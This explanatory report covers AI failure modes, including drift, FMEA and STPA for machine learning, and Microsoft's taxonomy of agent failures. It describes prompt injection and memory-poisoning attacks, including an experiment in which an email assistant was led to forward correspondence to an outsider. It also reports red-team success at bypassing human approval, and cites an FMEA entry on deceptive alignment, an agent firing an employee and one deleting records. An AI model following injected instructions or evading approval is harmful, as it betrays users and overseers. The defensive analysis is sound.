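# Identifying failure modes and attacks in AI systems: behavioural drift, instability and uncontrolled degradation

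## What counts as a failure mode, an attack, drift, instability and degradation

A failure mode is a specific way that a system, or a part of one, stops doing its intended job. Engineers list the failure modes of pumps, valves and circuit breakers in advance so they know what to watch for and how to respond. Developers and safety teams now try to do the same for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which is harder. An AI system can fail on its own, because its surroundings changed, because someone altered one of its parts, or because someone searched for an input that breaks it.

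Failures often go unnoticed for a long time. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 publicly documented incidents and found that 53% were silent, meaning they came to light only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. This figure excludes failures that nobody has found.

### The parts of a learned system

A learned system is software that gets most of its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Its core is a model, a large collection of numbers called weights that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data, which for a chatbot is a vast amount of text. Chatbots usually also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a score called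 the reward signal, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Once the model is in use, a developer normally places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text. Serving software passes each request to one of the computers that run the model and returns the reply.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write that a deployed system also includes the documents it retrieves, the tools it calls, its memory and the people who supervise it. They describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and takes the wrong action, yet no component appears to have failed on its own.

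Failure is harder to define for a trained AI system than for a pump. A pump has a specification, such as a number of litres per minute at a given pressure, and anyone with a gauge can check it. Developers tend to use training when nobody can write down the rules, so the examples and the reward signal serve as the specification, and both leave gaps. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) attributes failures of learned models in general to such gaps, specifically an inadequate definition of the operating conditions and expected inputs, much as aviation engineers treat fragile software as a fault in its requirements. The argument is persuasive for a system with one narrow job, but people can type anything into a chatbot, and it is doubtful that anyone could define those inputs in advance.

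In practice somebody chooses a measurement and a limit. asabuncuoglu13, in *Extending AI Failure Modes*, a blog essay, writes the condition as

metric(x) > δ

where δ is the highest acceptable value. The formula is adapted from Heim, Wright and Shriver (2025), in *A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning*. The hard part is choosing δ: the essay warns that a risk team may set a strict limit for one critical group of users while the developers assume a looser average. The choice of measurement matters as much. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer that rests on invalid reasoning as a failure, and they count it as a success when a system declines to answer because its reasoning lacks support. Another team could reasonably decide otherwise and would then report a different failure rate for the same system.

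### Failure mode, cause and effect

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, maintains an online dictionary called Electropedia. Its entry *failure* (2015) defines a failure as "loss of ability to perform as required". Electropedia defines a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs", for example a valve that does not open. The cause is the set of circumstances that leads to the failure, and according to Electropedia's *failure cause* (2024), it can arise as early as the specification. The effect is what the failure does to the rest of the system and to the people who depend on it.

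Air Canada's chatbot illustrates the difference. It told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. The failure mode was that the chatbot presented a nonexistent policy as fact. The cause, according to Bajaj, was that no component checked the chatbot's claims against the airline's policies. The immediate effect was a misinformed customer, and the final effect was that a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable.

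People easily confuse a failure mode with its causes and effects, because "the chatbot was wrong" can describe any of them. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is based on keeping them separate. It uses a worksheet to list each failure mode with its causes, effects, scores and countermeasures. The IEC standard, *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), covers hardware, software and human action in any combination.

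### Accidents and attacks

Some failures happen without anyone intending harm. Others happen under an adversarial condition, which someone creates on purpose to make a system fail. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) list eleven intentional failures and six unintentional ones in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*. Microsoft, where some of them worked, later announced a separate list for AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text, in *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025).

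An accident and an attack can involve nearly the same physical event. A noisy image that confuses a classifier is an accident if the noise comes from a poor sensor, but an attack if someone computed the noise to make a normal X-ray register as abnormal. Siva Kumar and colleagues count seven of the eleven attacks as violating no access rule in the traditional sense, because the attacker sends queries or contributes data just as a legitimate user would.

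In this report, prompt injection means instructions hidden in content an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, which the system then follows as if its user had given them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term more broadly and calls this version "indirect prompt injection". A backdoor is a behaviour planted in training that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a particular phrase. One way to plant it is data poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of the training data.

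The usual way to measure a model is an evaluation, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The result is typically an average, and for accidents an average is informative as long as real questions resemble the test questions. Attackers do not pick their questions at random. Suppose that one question in a million makes a model misbehave. A test with 1,000 random questions will miss the problem about 99.9% of the time, while a person who finds that one question can send it all day. If fail(x) is 1 when input x produces a failure and 0 when it does not, the two quantities are:

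- average case: the expected value of fail(x) over ordinary inputs
- worst case: the maximum of fail(x) over all inputs that an attacker can send

In the example the average is one in a million and the maximum is 1.

Vassilev and colleagues equate accuracy with average-case performance and robustness with worst-case performance, and they report that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do worse against attacks. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. An attacker still has to find that prompt, so Vassilev and colleagues regard adversarial testing as worthwhile because it makes attacks harder, but they advise organisations with much at stake to consider other protections too.

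### Drift, instability and degradation

Drift is change over time. Data drift is a change in P(x), the distribution of inputs x a system receives, compared with the inputs its developers trained or tested it on. Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), the probability of the correct answer y given the input x, so a rule that was once right becomes wrong. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) gives a medical example of each. New laboratory instruments cause data drift by shifting the values that reach a model, and new treatment guidelines cause concept drift by altering how those values relate to patients' outcomes. Either kind of drift can make a model perform worse even if the model itself has not changed. Statistical tests can detect data drift from the inputs alone, but detecting concept drift generally requires knowing the correct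 answers.

Behavioural drift is an unintended change over time in how a system responds to the same kind of input. It often follows an update to the weights, the system prompt or the serving software, and the update itself may be deliberate. Usage in the literature is loose. For example, Bajaj's "model drift" category covers both a provider's unannounced update and a shift in users' inputs. This grouping may be adequate for sorting incidents, but the two problems need different repairs.

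Instability means large differences in output from repeated runs or trivially different inputs, such as a question with one word moved. It can occur without any time passing. An answer that differs between Monday and Friday could be drift or instability, and telling them apart requires repeated runs on each day. For this reason, Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often a system succeeds on every one of several attempts at a task. If a system's average success rate is 90% and its attempts are independent, it will succeed on five in a row only 59% of the time.

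Degradation is a loss of quality, which may result from drift, instability or a technical fault. It is uncontrolled when nobody chose it and no safeguard stops or limits it. An operator who switches to a smaller model during heavy traffic also lowers quality, but knowingly and within limits. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (2025) describes a safeguard that limits degradation. When one group of inputs fails, a backup model that never used those inputs takes over. Operators can predict how well the backup will perform, but not how far the main model would degrade without those inputs.

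A safeguard works only if something triggers it, and an alarm based on accuracy would not have gone off in a study of AI agents that Bajaj cites. Accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of measurement, while the variety of the outputs shrank by a factor of 6.5.

### One assistant, five faults

An invented example brings these terms together. A shop runs an assistant that answers questions about refunds. The assistant uses an outside provider's model, which the shop reaches through an endpoint, the network address where a provider serves a named model. The shop's refund rules are in the system prompt. Before launch, the staff wrote 500 test questions with correct answers, and the assistant got 96% of them right. Some months later, customers start to complain that the assistant gave them wrong information about their refunds.

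One possibility is data drift caused by a change in customers. The shop has begun selling to businesses, whose purchases fall under different rules, but the system prompt covers only private buyers. If the staff repeat their evaluation, they will get 96% again because none of the 500 questions comes from a business. They need new test questions and an extended set of rules, and they could send business customers to a person until those are ready.

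Concept drift occurs when the questions stay the same but the correct answers change. Suppose the law changes to give buyers 30 days to return goods instead of 14. An AI system whose system prompt still contains the 14-day limit will keep giving the old answer, which is now wrong. The evaluation won't detect the error because its answer key contains the old limit too, so staff must correct both the system prompt and the key.

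Suppose instead that the provider has updated the model behind the endpoint, and the new version is more eager to please and promises refunds that the rules exclude. This is behavioural drift. The old evaluation is useful here, because the score will drop if the 500 questions include requests for such refunds. The obvious response is a rollback, which returns a deployed system to an earlier version. The shop can do that only if the provider still offers the earlier version; otherwise it has to adjust the system prompt or change models. A rollback would not have helped with the new law, because the earlier version has the same outdated rule.

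Another customer asks the same question twice within a minute and gets a yes and then a no. Nothing has changed over time, and the problem may have been there since launch. One run through the 500 questions can easily miss this instability, so the staff have to ask each question several times. A sensible remedy is to have ordinary code calculate the return deadline from the date of purchase and use the model only to put the result into words.

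The last possibility is a server fault. One machine in twenty corrupts the text it sends back, so "30 days" sometimes arrives as "80 days". Nothing is wrong with the weights, the rules or the law, so retraining would not help. If no check catches the corrupted replies, this is uncontrolled degradation, and it lasts until an engineer takes the machine out of service. The evaluation will show the fault only if enough test questions reach the bad machine.

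In all five cases the customer sees a wrong answer about a refund. Bajaj makes the same point with less tidy cases, including legal citations that a chatbot made up, outdated regulations from an old search index, and a provider's unannounced update. All of them look like a model that "produced wrong output", but each needs a different repair. This makes it hard to choose a response from the size of the problem alone. Al-Horani and Tadesse propose three levels of alert for hospitals: investigate, recalibrate (adjust the model's predicted probabilities to match what actually happens) and roll back. They sensibly have people look for the root cause first, since a large drop in performance after a change in treatment guidelines would otherwise trigger a rollback to a model that is just as out of date.

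Symptoms alone therefore say little about a failure, and the nine cases that follow put the same five questions to each:

1. What failed?
2. Why did it fail?
3. Who noticed, and how long did it take?
4. What did people do about it?
5. Would a list drawn up beforehand have contained it?

It is easy to answer the fifth question too generously. The entry "the model gives wrong answers" covers every fault in the refund example, but it is too vague to have helped with any of them. An entry should count only if it is specific enough for someone to know what to watch for. An example is "the return period changes and the answer key does not".

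## Failure mode and effects analysis applied to machine learning

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) began with the US military in the 1940s, according to IBM, and later spread to car making, aerospace and medical devices. American and German car industry associations merged their versions into one handbook in 2019. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), a standard from the engineering association SAE International, covers software as well as products and manufacturing processes. Microsoft drew on the method for its list of failure modes in AI agents.

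According to *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025), a team starts by writing down what each part of a system is supposed to do, then bases the rest of the worksheet on that. This works well for a part like a bearing, which can crack or break. A neural network has no such parts, because it may have millions of weights and nobody can say what any one of them is supposed to do.

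### Treating development as a production line

Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, avoid this problem by analysing how developers make a model instead of the model itself. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops driverless trucks. Factories have long used a variant called process FMEA, which lists what can go wrong at each step of manufacturing. The ML FMEA applies this method to the machine learning "pipeline", the steps that lead from a request for data to a model in use.

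The pipeline has eleven steps. For each one, the team asks what the step contributes, how it could fail, what would cause the failure, and which known practice would prevent that cause. The table gives one of the paper's examples for each step.

| Step | Possible failure | Suggested countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | Late requests lead to training on outdated data, such as the wrong season | State the season, place and time of day that the data must cover |
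| 2. Collect data | The recordings leave out too many situations | Sample widely, including rare events |
| 3. Ingest data (bring it into one store) | Lost messages leave gaps in the recordings | Buffer the data and resend what is missing |
| 4. Validate data | A dirty sensor distorts the images | Compare readings with a stored baseline |
| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias | Follow one standard cleaning procedure |
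| 6. Train model | The model fits its training examples too closely | Check performance across different subsets of the data |
| 7. Tune model | The adjusted model does badly on new data | Evaluate it on a separate set of data |
| 8. Analyse model | The team relies on a single measure | Use several measures and study the errors |
| 9. Deploy model | The team cannot undo a bad release | Build in a rollback |
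| 10. Validate model | The test data derive from the training data | Collect an independent test set |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | Performance drifts without anyone noticing | Monitor for data drift and concept drift |

Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" help the team think of failures. In preprocessing, "missing" suggests badly handled gaps in the data, and "incorrect" suggests a scaling error that distorts the relations between values.

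Some of the countermeasures are poorly suited to the failures they address. For a badly chosen algorithm, the paper recommends automatic tuning, which improves the chosen algorithm without showing whether another would have been better. In Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), an online presentation of the method, Schmitt more usefully advised training two or three kinds of model in the same way and comparing them.

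The pipeline also assumes that one organisation builds, releases and monitors the model. A shop that rents a chatbot from an outside provider has no control over the first eight steps. It can use the last three, but the listed failures don't include an unannounced update by the provider.

### One row of the worksheet

Schmitt and colleagues filled in four columns of the worksheet in advance: the pipeline step, the model's failure mode, the causes and the current best practice. The development team adapts these entries and completes the rest. A process FMEA team normally includes engineers from several disciplines and other people involved in the process. Torc explained that the severity score comes from an analysis of the whole vehicle, because the consequences of a missed pedestrian depend on the truck, not the pipeline. Safety assessors then use the finished worksheet to see which risks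 remain.

Here is an invented row for a perception model, the part of a driverless truck's software that recognises objects in camera images. Scores run from 1 to 10, and higher is worse.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step and function | Collect data: record the conditions in which the truck will drive |
| Guide word | Too little |
| Failure mode of the model | Does not detect pedestrians on unlit roads |
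| Effect on the vehicle | The truck brakes late or not at all and may kill someone |
| Severity | 9 |
| Cause | Only 2% of training images show night scenes, but 40% of driving will be at night |
| Occurrence | 4 |
| Current control | Recording on many routes, with no quota for time of day |
| Detection | 8 |
| Risk priority number | 9 × 4 × 8 = 288 |
| Recommended action | Record more night routes and build a separate night test |
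| Owner | Head of data collection |

The detection score is high because the existing test would probably miss the problem. If the test images come from the same recordings, only 2% of them show night scenes. A model that fails on half of those loses one percentage point of overall accuracy.

Recording more night routes might lower the occurrence score from 4 to 2, which would halve the risk priority number to 144. The separate night test might then lower the detection score from 8 to 3, reducing the number to 54. Severity stays at 9, since a missed pedestrian is as dangerous as before. To lower it, the company would have to change how the truck operates, for example by reducing its speed at night.

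The same failure mode can have another cause, which needs its own row. Suppose the truck's recordings include plenty of night scenes, but the people who label the images overlook pedestrians in the dark. More recordings would then add more wrong labels. A Torc safety engineer warned in the online presentation that analysts tend to recommend more training data when the real problem may be systematic labelling errors.

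The worksheet covers most of this report's five questions about each case. It has columns for what fails, why, and who must do what about it. It is weaker on how long a failure lasts, because the detection score rates only the chance that a team will miss a fault, which could then last a week or a year.

### The risk priority number and its replacement

The risk priority number (RPN) is

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

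and ranges from 1 to 1,000. Teams deal with the highest numbers first.

However, very different risks can get the same number. With more night recordings but no night test, the row above scores 9 × 2 × 8 = 144. Another row might cover worn signs in depots, which the model often cannot read, so that the truck stops and waits for a remote operator. Scores of 4 × 6 × 6 also give 144, although this failure causes a delay and the first may kill someone. In all, 18 combinations of scores produce 144, with severities from 2 to 9.

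Multiplying the scores is wrong because they are ranks. An 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has shown it to be twice as bad. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which applies FMEA to radiotherapy, likewise describes the scores as experts' ordinal ratings, not measured risks. Multiplication also means that a small disagreement over one score can greatly change the RPN. If one engineer rates the occurrence of the night failure at 3 instead of 2, its RPN rises from 144 to 216. A one-point increase in the occurrence score for the depot failure raises its RPN only to 168.

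Occurrence is especially hard to score for AI because a new model has no history, whereas a manufacturer may have decades of records on bearings. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) offers a sample FMEA entry for training an AI system with human feedback. The failure mode is "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. The suggested cause is that training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. The entry rates severity as catastrophic and occurrence as "low but non-zero", which could mean almost any score in the lower half of the scale. Occurrence is similarly hard to score for attacks, because their frequency depends on whether somebody has found the weakness.

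According to Reliamag's engineering guide *How to Perform FMEA*, the car industry's 2019 handbook replaced the RPN with a rating called action priority because of the RPN's mathematical problems. The team still gives three scores but looks up their combination in a table instead of multiplying them. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, and assigns a high, medium or low priority. If the priority is high, the team must improve its controls or document why the existing ones are adequate. The night failure, with scores of 9, 2 and 8, gets a high priority, and the depot failure, with 4, 6 and 6, gets a medium one.

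This solves the ranking problem in the example, though the resulting priorities are only as reliable as the scores people look up in the table. The ML FMEA worksheet still had an RPN column in 2025, six years after the handbook dropped it. A team could easily replace RPN with action priority, since the rest of the row would stay the same.

### What happened when engineers used it

When Schmitt and colleagues first published the ML FMEA, it was a concept that they acknowledged still needed a practical demonstration. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports on applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots, and adds two steps to the pipeline. One, called "Step Zero", defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system before anyone requests data. The other covers the construction of the reward signal or of the "ground truth", the correct answers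 that a model learns from.

The second addition covers labelling, which surprisingly had no separate step in the original pipeline. A perception model can learn to ignore pedestrians from wrong labels as well as from missing images. The mention of reward signals also makes the method more relevant to chatbots.

The traditional scoring criteria also proved ambiguous when engineers applied them to machine learning, so the 2026 paper introduces new criteria for all three scores. It also matches the worksheet to the requirements of five safety standards and guidance documents, which should help companies that have to satisfy an assessor. Its abstract calls the methodology "proven" and refers to safety benefits, but it gives no measured reduction in failures. To measure one, researchers would have to compare similar projects with and without the ML FMEA. The applications do show that engineers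 can use the method, and they exposed omissions in the first version.

An FMEA takes a lot of time and depends heavily on the experience of the people doing it. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined whether large language models (LLMs) could supplement the experts. Medical physicists, quality engineers and software developers independently asked four LLMs how the workflow of a radiotherapy planning program might fail.

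LLMs seem to be weak at deciding how to detect failures. In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026) found that LLMs could not reliably devise new detection measures and that complex or badly drawn system diagrams made the LLMs' output worse. Their procedure has people check this output.

### Failures between parts that work

The main objection to FMEA is that a system can fail even when each part works correctly. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, argues that dividing a complex system into components is impractical for understanding its failures, because some of its properties arise only when the components interact. A list organised by component or pipeline step has no obvious row for these properties.

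Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested an early-stage AI agent with this kind of problem. The agent was supposed to find errors in companies' financial documents. The researchers created 120 sets of ten documents, planted one error in each of 100 sets, and ran the agent 220 times on versions with and without errors. It never reported an error. One component identified each document's type but did not pass that information on, so the next component treated every document as an invoice. Another component was supposed to compare related documents but received none.

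Boston and colleagues knew about both defects beforehand. Their monitoring software flagged the invoice problem on every run and produced 10,453 findings, which they sorted using severity levels adapted from FMEA. Under their rules, 10,210 "marginal" findings went to automatic tracking and 243 "critical" ones went to people. They present this as a 43-fold reduction in human work, which is accurate but makes the result look better than it was. Of the 243 critical findings, 220 arose because the simulator had counted hidden computer files as documents. The rules classed all 10,057 findings about the invoice problem as marginal, even though that problem helped make the agent useless. Scoring the severity of each finding separately can badly understate a fault that hides everything else.

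The ML FMEA covers this failure only through a general entry in its deployment step, that integration can hide a model's failures and introduce new ones. This is too vague to prompt anyone to check whether the document type reaches the next component. The countermeasure listed beside it is more useful because it requires a model to meet performance thresholds before release. An agent that finds none of 100 planted errors would fail any sensible threshold, even if nobody knew the cause.

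System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method designed for failures of interaction. It starts from the harm that people want to avoid and works back to the instructions that could produce it. Mylius describes four stages:

1. Identify the losses that would be unacceptable and the hazards, or dangerous states of the system, that could lead to them.
2. Map the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions to whom and what feedback comes back. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.
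3. For each instruction, ask whether it could be dangerous if the controller does not give it, gives it when it causes harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out the scenarios in which this could happen.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent has three tools, which list events, change events and send emails. In the example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues about the change. All three tools work correctly, but the email reveals the reason for the move.

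In STPA, the loss is the user's privacy, and one instruction to examine is "send the email". If the agent does not send it, colleagues arrive at the wrong time. If the email includes details of the appointment, it reveals private information. If the agent sends it before the new time is final, colleagues may get the wrong time. Duration hardly matters for a single email. Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements: emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and every attendee must promptly hear about a change.

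They then turn the requirements into rules that separate software would enforce, so that safety does not depend on the LLM's judgement. One rule blocks any email containing data the recipient should not see, and the other requires one email to each attendee after every change. They tested the rules in a formal model of the system, using a program that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. The result is strong for the formal model, but they have yet to build the enforcement software for real agents. The rules also need reliable labels showing which data are private, and tools currently do not have to supply them.

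A good FMEA team might have found the same problem by listing "email reveals private information" as a failure of the whole agent. The objection applies mostly to teams that only examine components one at a time. STPA makes such an omission less likely because the team has to ask the same questions about every instruction, but it does little to explain why a model chooses a harmful instruction because it treats the model as one controller among others.

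Direct comparisons of the two methods on AI systems would be stronger evidence than these arguments. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging for such a small effort, but the estimate was made in hindsight, and the pilot does not show what the same engineers would have found with FMEA. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) used three case studies, including image generators, to develop a guideline for applying STPA to AI.

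*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses an LLM to analyse hazards. The controllers include the LLM, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call. The hazards include a report emailed with unresolved validation errors, a system description tampered with to steer the analysis, and results that come from different model versions without anyone noticing. A team can guard against the last hazard by recording the model version with every result and checking that the versions match before combining results.

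## Microsoft's list of failure modes in AI agents and its revision after a year of attacks

Microsoft's red team is a group of staff who attack the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do. In April 2025 the team published a list of ways AI agents can fail, which was largely a forecast. It then spent a year attacking agents already in use, and in June 2026 it revised the list. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* is the public summary of that revision, which serves as a check on the original forecast.

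### How the team made the first list

The team started with failures it had found while attacking Microsoft's own agents. According to Microsoft, other groups in the company then vetted the entries, and outside developers commented in interviews. The work also included threat modelling, in which engineers examine a system's design to work out who could attack each part and how. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, the white paper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues that contains the full list, describes the exercise as a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of current agents and those they expected in future.

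Agents differ too much to be described by a single set of components, so Bryan and colleagues worked from five abilities that most agents have some or all of: making decisions on their own, observing their surroundings, changing those surroundings, remembering, and working with other agents. Each entry on their list describes a failure and gives an invented scenario. No entry has a score for severity or likelihood, so readers have to decide which failures to deal with first.

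The 27 entries fall into four groups.

| | New to agents | Already known from other AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 6 entries, such as a malicious agent that poses as an existing one | 10 entries, such as prompt injection, memory poisoning and evasion of human approval |
| Safety | 4 entries, such as an organisation forgetting how to do work it has handed to agents | 7 entries, such as invented facts and misread instructions |

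The list separates security failures, in which the system loses confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which harm users or society. This division differs from the one between attacks and accidents, and some entries fit it awkwardly. In one scenario, a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee through the personnel system. This entry appears under security, although nobody attacked the system. In another, an agent has to add records to a database that is nearly full, so it deletes all the old records to make room. That entry is listed under safety, even though deleting the records is a loss of integrity. Anyone using the list to plan tests would therefore need to read both the security and safety rows.

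Bryan and colleagues deliberately left out of the list any failures that an agent inherits from its underlying model, unless the agent makes them worse or adds something new.

### Prompt injection

Bryan and colleagues describe prompt injection as potentially the most significant failure mode for agents. It works because a language model receives everything as one long text, including the system prompt, the user's request, and any web pages, emails or files the agent has fetched. Developers can label the parts and train a model to respect the labels, but nothing in the model's design guarantees that it will treat a fetched email as information rather than instructions.

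In an attack, the agent reads the attacker's text during an ordinary task, such as summarising an inbox, and carries out the instruction hidden in it with the user's permissions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of the model Claude Fable 5.1, points out that an attacker does not have to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. The agents at risk are those that can both read private data and act on the user's behalf.

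Bryan and colleagues recommend using ordinary code to control which tools and data an agent can use at each point, so that the defence does not depend on the model recognising the attack. If an agent cannot send messages while it reads outside content, an injected order to send something has no effect. These limits make the agent less capable, and Bryan and colleagues leave developers to decide how much capability to give up in a particular setting.

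### Memory poisoning

An injected instruction normally lasts as long as the task. In memory poisoning, the attacker gets the instruction into the notes an agent keeps between sessions. The agent may then follow it every time it retrieves those notes, so one successful injection can cause many later failures.

Bryan and colleagues tried this on an email assistant they had built with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assistant decided for itself what to remember. They first sent it a poisoned email containing an instruction to forward correspondence about the company's software to an outsider. They then sent 30 ordinary test emails, ten of which concerned the software and needed a reply. In the first round, the attack worked four times out of ten.

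The other six attempts failed only because the assistant had not checked its memory before replying. The researchers then changed the system prompt to tell it to check its memory before answering any email, a change many developers would make simply to get better answers. The attack's success rate rose to more than 80%. Ten emails are a small sample, but the rate fairly clearly rose because the assistant was now more consistently checking the memory that held the attacker's instruction.

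A normal quality test would have missed the problem, because the assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly. The planted memory resembles a backdoor planted in training, except that it sits in a database where an engineer can find and delete it. Microsoft recommends validating each new memory outside the agent, giving few components access to the memory, and storing items in a fixed format. Bryan and colleagues add a check when the agent retrieves a memory, before it acts on it.

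### What a year of attacks confirmed

The red team most consistently succeeded in bypassing the step where a person must approve an agent's action, which Microsoft says happened with "very high" frequency. Prompt injection and memory poisoning followed at "high frequency", often together. Prompt injection through outside content was the most reliable way into a system.

All three were on the 2025 list, in the group of failures already known from other AI systems, so the forecast was right about the most serious problems. The summary of the attacks mentions none of the ten entries that the team had considered new to agents, such as an added agent that impersonates another, possibly because few of the attacked systems had several agents working together. Microsoft writes that the year's findings falsified some predictions, but does not name them in the summary. Naming them would make the list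 more useful by showing readers which failures they can worry about less.

The evidence is also limited because the public summary gives frequencies only in words. It omits the number of systems attacked, the number of attempts and the share that succeeded, so readers cannot tell whether "very high" means 60% or 95%. The team that wrote the list also carried out the attacks, and people tend to find the failures they are looking for. A year of attacks by testers who had never seen the list would have been a stricter test.

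The red team noticed these failures while looking for them. An ordinary operator might have taken longer, since Microsoft reports that most systems lacked the monitoring needed to detect some of the most effective attacks.

### The seven additions

Besides the attacks, three changes in technology contributed to the revision. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, appeared in January 2026 and spread quickly. An audit soon found 512 vulnerabilities in it, and its marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) became the usual way to connect models to outside tools, and in 2025 the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities gained 99 entries for MCP-related software. Agents that operate a computer through its screen also moved from research into everyday use.

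| Added category | What happens | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, tool or prompt template from an outside supplier contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour | List every outside component, verify where it came from and fix its version |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to fit the task steer the agent towards a different goal | Test for it before release |
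| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims an identity or permissions it does not have, and the coordinating agent believes it | Require cryptographic proof of identity |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | A screen looks harmless to a person but carries instructions for the agent | Test for it before release |
| Session context contamination | Material that enters early in a session distorts the agent's later reasoning | Record the source of each item and keep outside content apart from trusted instructions |
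| MCP and plugin abuse | A malicious tool server exploits the trust that the protocol places in it | Treat tool descriptions as code: verify them before installation and watch for changes |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, its system prompt's structure or its approval rules, which helps an attacker plan | Test for it before release |

The summary recommends mandatory tests for goal hijacking, visual attacks and disclosure, but no specific protection against them. Some of the 2025 advice still applies. Code that limits an agent's tools also limits what a hijacked agent can do, and a developer can restrict which parts of a screen an agent may use.

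Four of the seven new entries, goal hijacking, trust escalation, supply chain compromise and plugin abuse, are more specific versions of the 2025 list's entries on compromised agents, impersonating agents and compromised tools. A team that took the old entry on compromised tools seriously would have checked a plugin's code but might not have checked its description, which is plain English and can do the same damage. An entry must tell people what to watch for, and the old one was only half adequate by that standard.

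The remaining three had no real counterpart. Computer-use agents were uncommon in April 2025, so the omission of visual attacks is understandable. The omission of disclosure is more surprising, because people had been extracting system prompts from chatbots for years. Those leaks mostly caused embarrassment, but an attacker who gets the same information from an agent learns which tools exist and what triggers a human review. Many of the red team's most damaging attacks depended on this information, which the team could often get just by asking. A team that compiles a list from past experience can easily miss that a known and fairly harmless failure has become serious because the system around it has changed.

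### Why a corrupted session can look normal

Session context contamination is the least intuitive addition. At each step an agent chooses its next action from

P(action | context)

where the context is all the text that has accumulated in the session so far. Something that entered at the first step is therefore still affecting the choice at the twentieth. A filter that examines only the twentieth action cannot see that influence.

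A hypothetical agent helps an office choose a supplier. Early in the session, it reads a brochure that falsely claims the supplier has already passed the office's security review. The claim contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for injected instructions does not catch it. The agent records the claim in its notes, ranks the supplier highly, skips the security review, and drafts a contract. Each step is reasonable given the previous one, and a person who checked any step alone would probably approve it.

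The error becomes visible only when someone asks where the statement about the security review came from, so Microsoft recommends tracking the source of everything in the context. If the claim were labelled "supplier's brochure", simple code could refuse to count it as a completed review. Microsoft also advises limiting how much outside content can influence one session and monitoring the whole session for unusual accumulation. Monitoring is harder because it requires some idea of what a normal session looks like.

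### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

The success rate of a single injection is a poor measure of the danger, because emails cost almost nothing to send and an attacker can try many times. If an agent resists 95% of injections (p = 0.05), the probability that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The attacker has a better than even chance after 14 tries and a 99% chance after 90.

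Measured success rates also rise with repeated attempts, but more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older Anthropic model from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten tries and 99% for a hundred.

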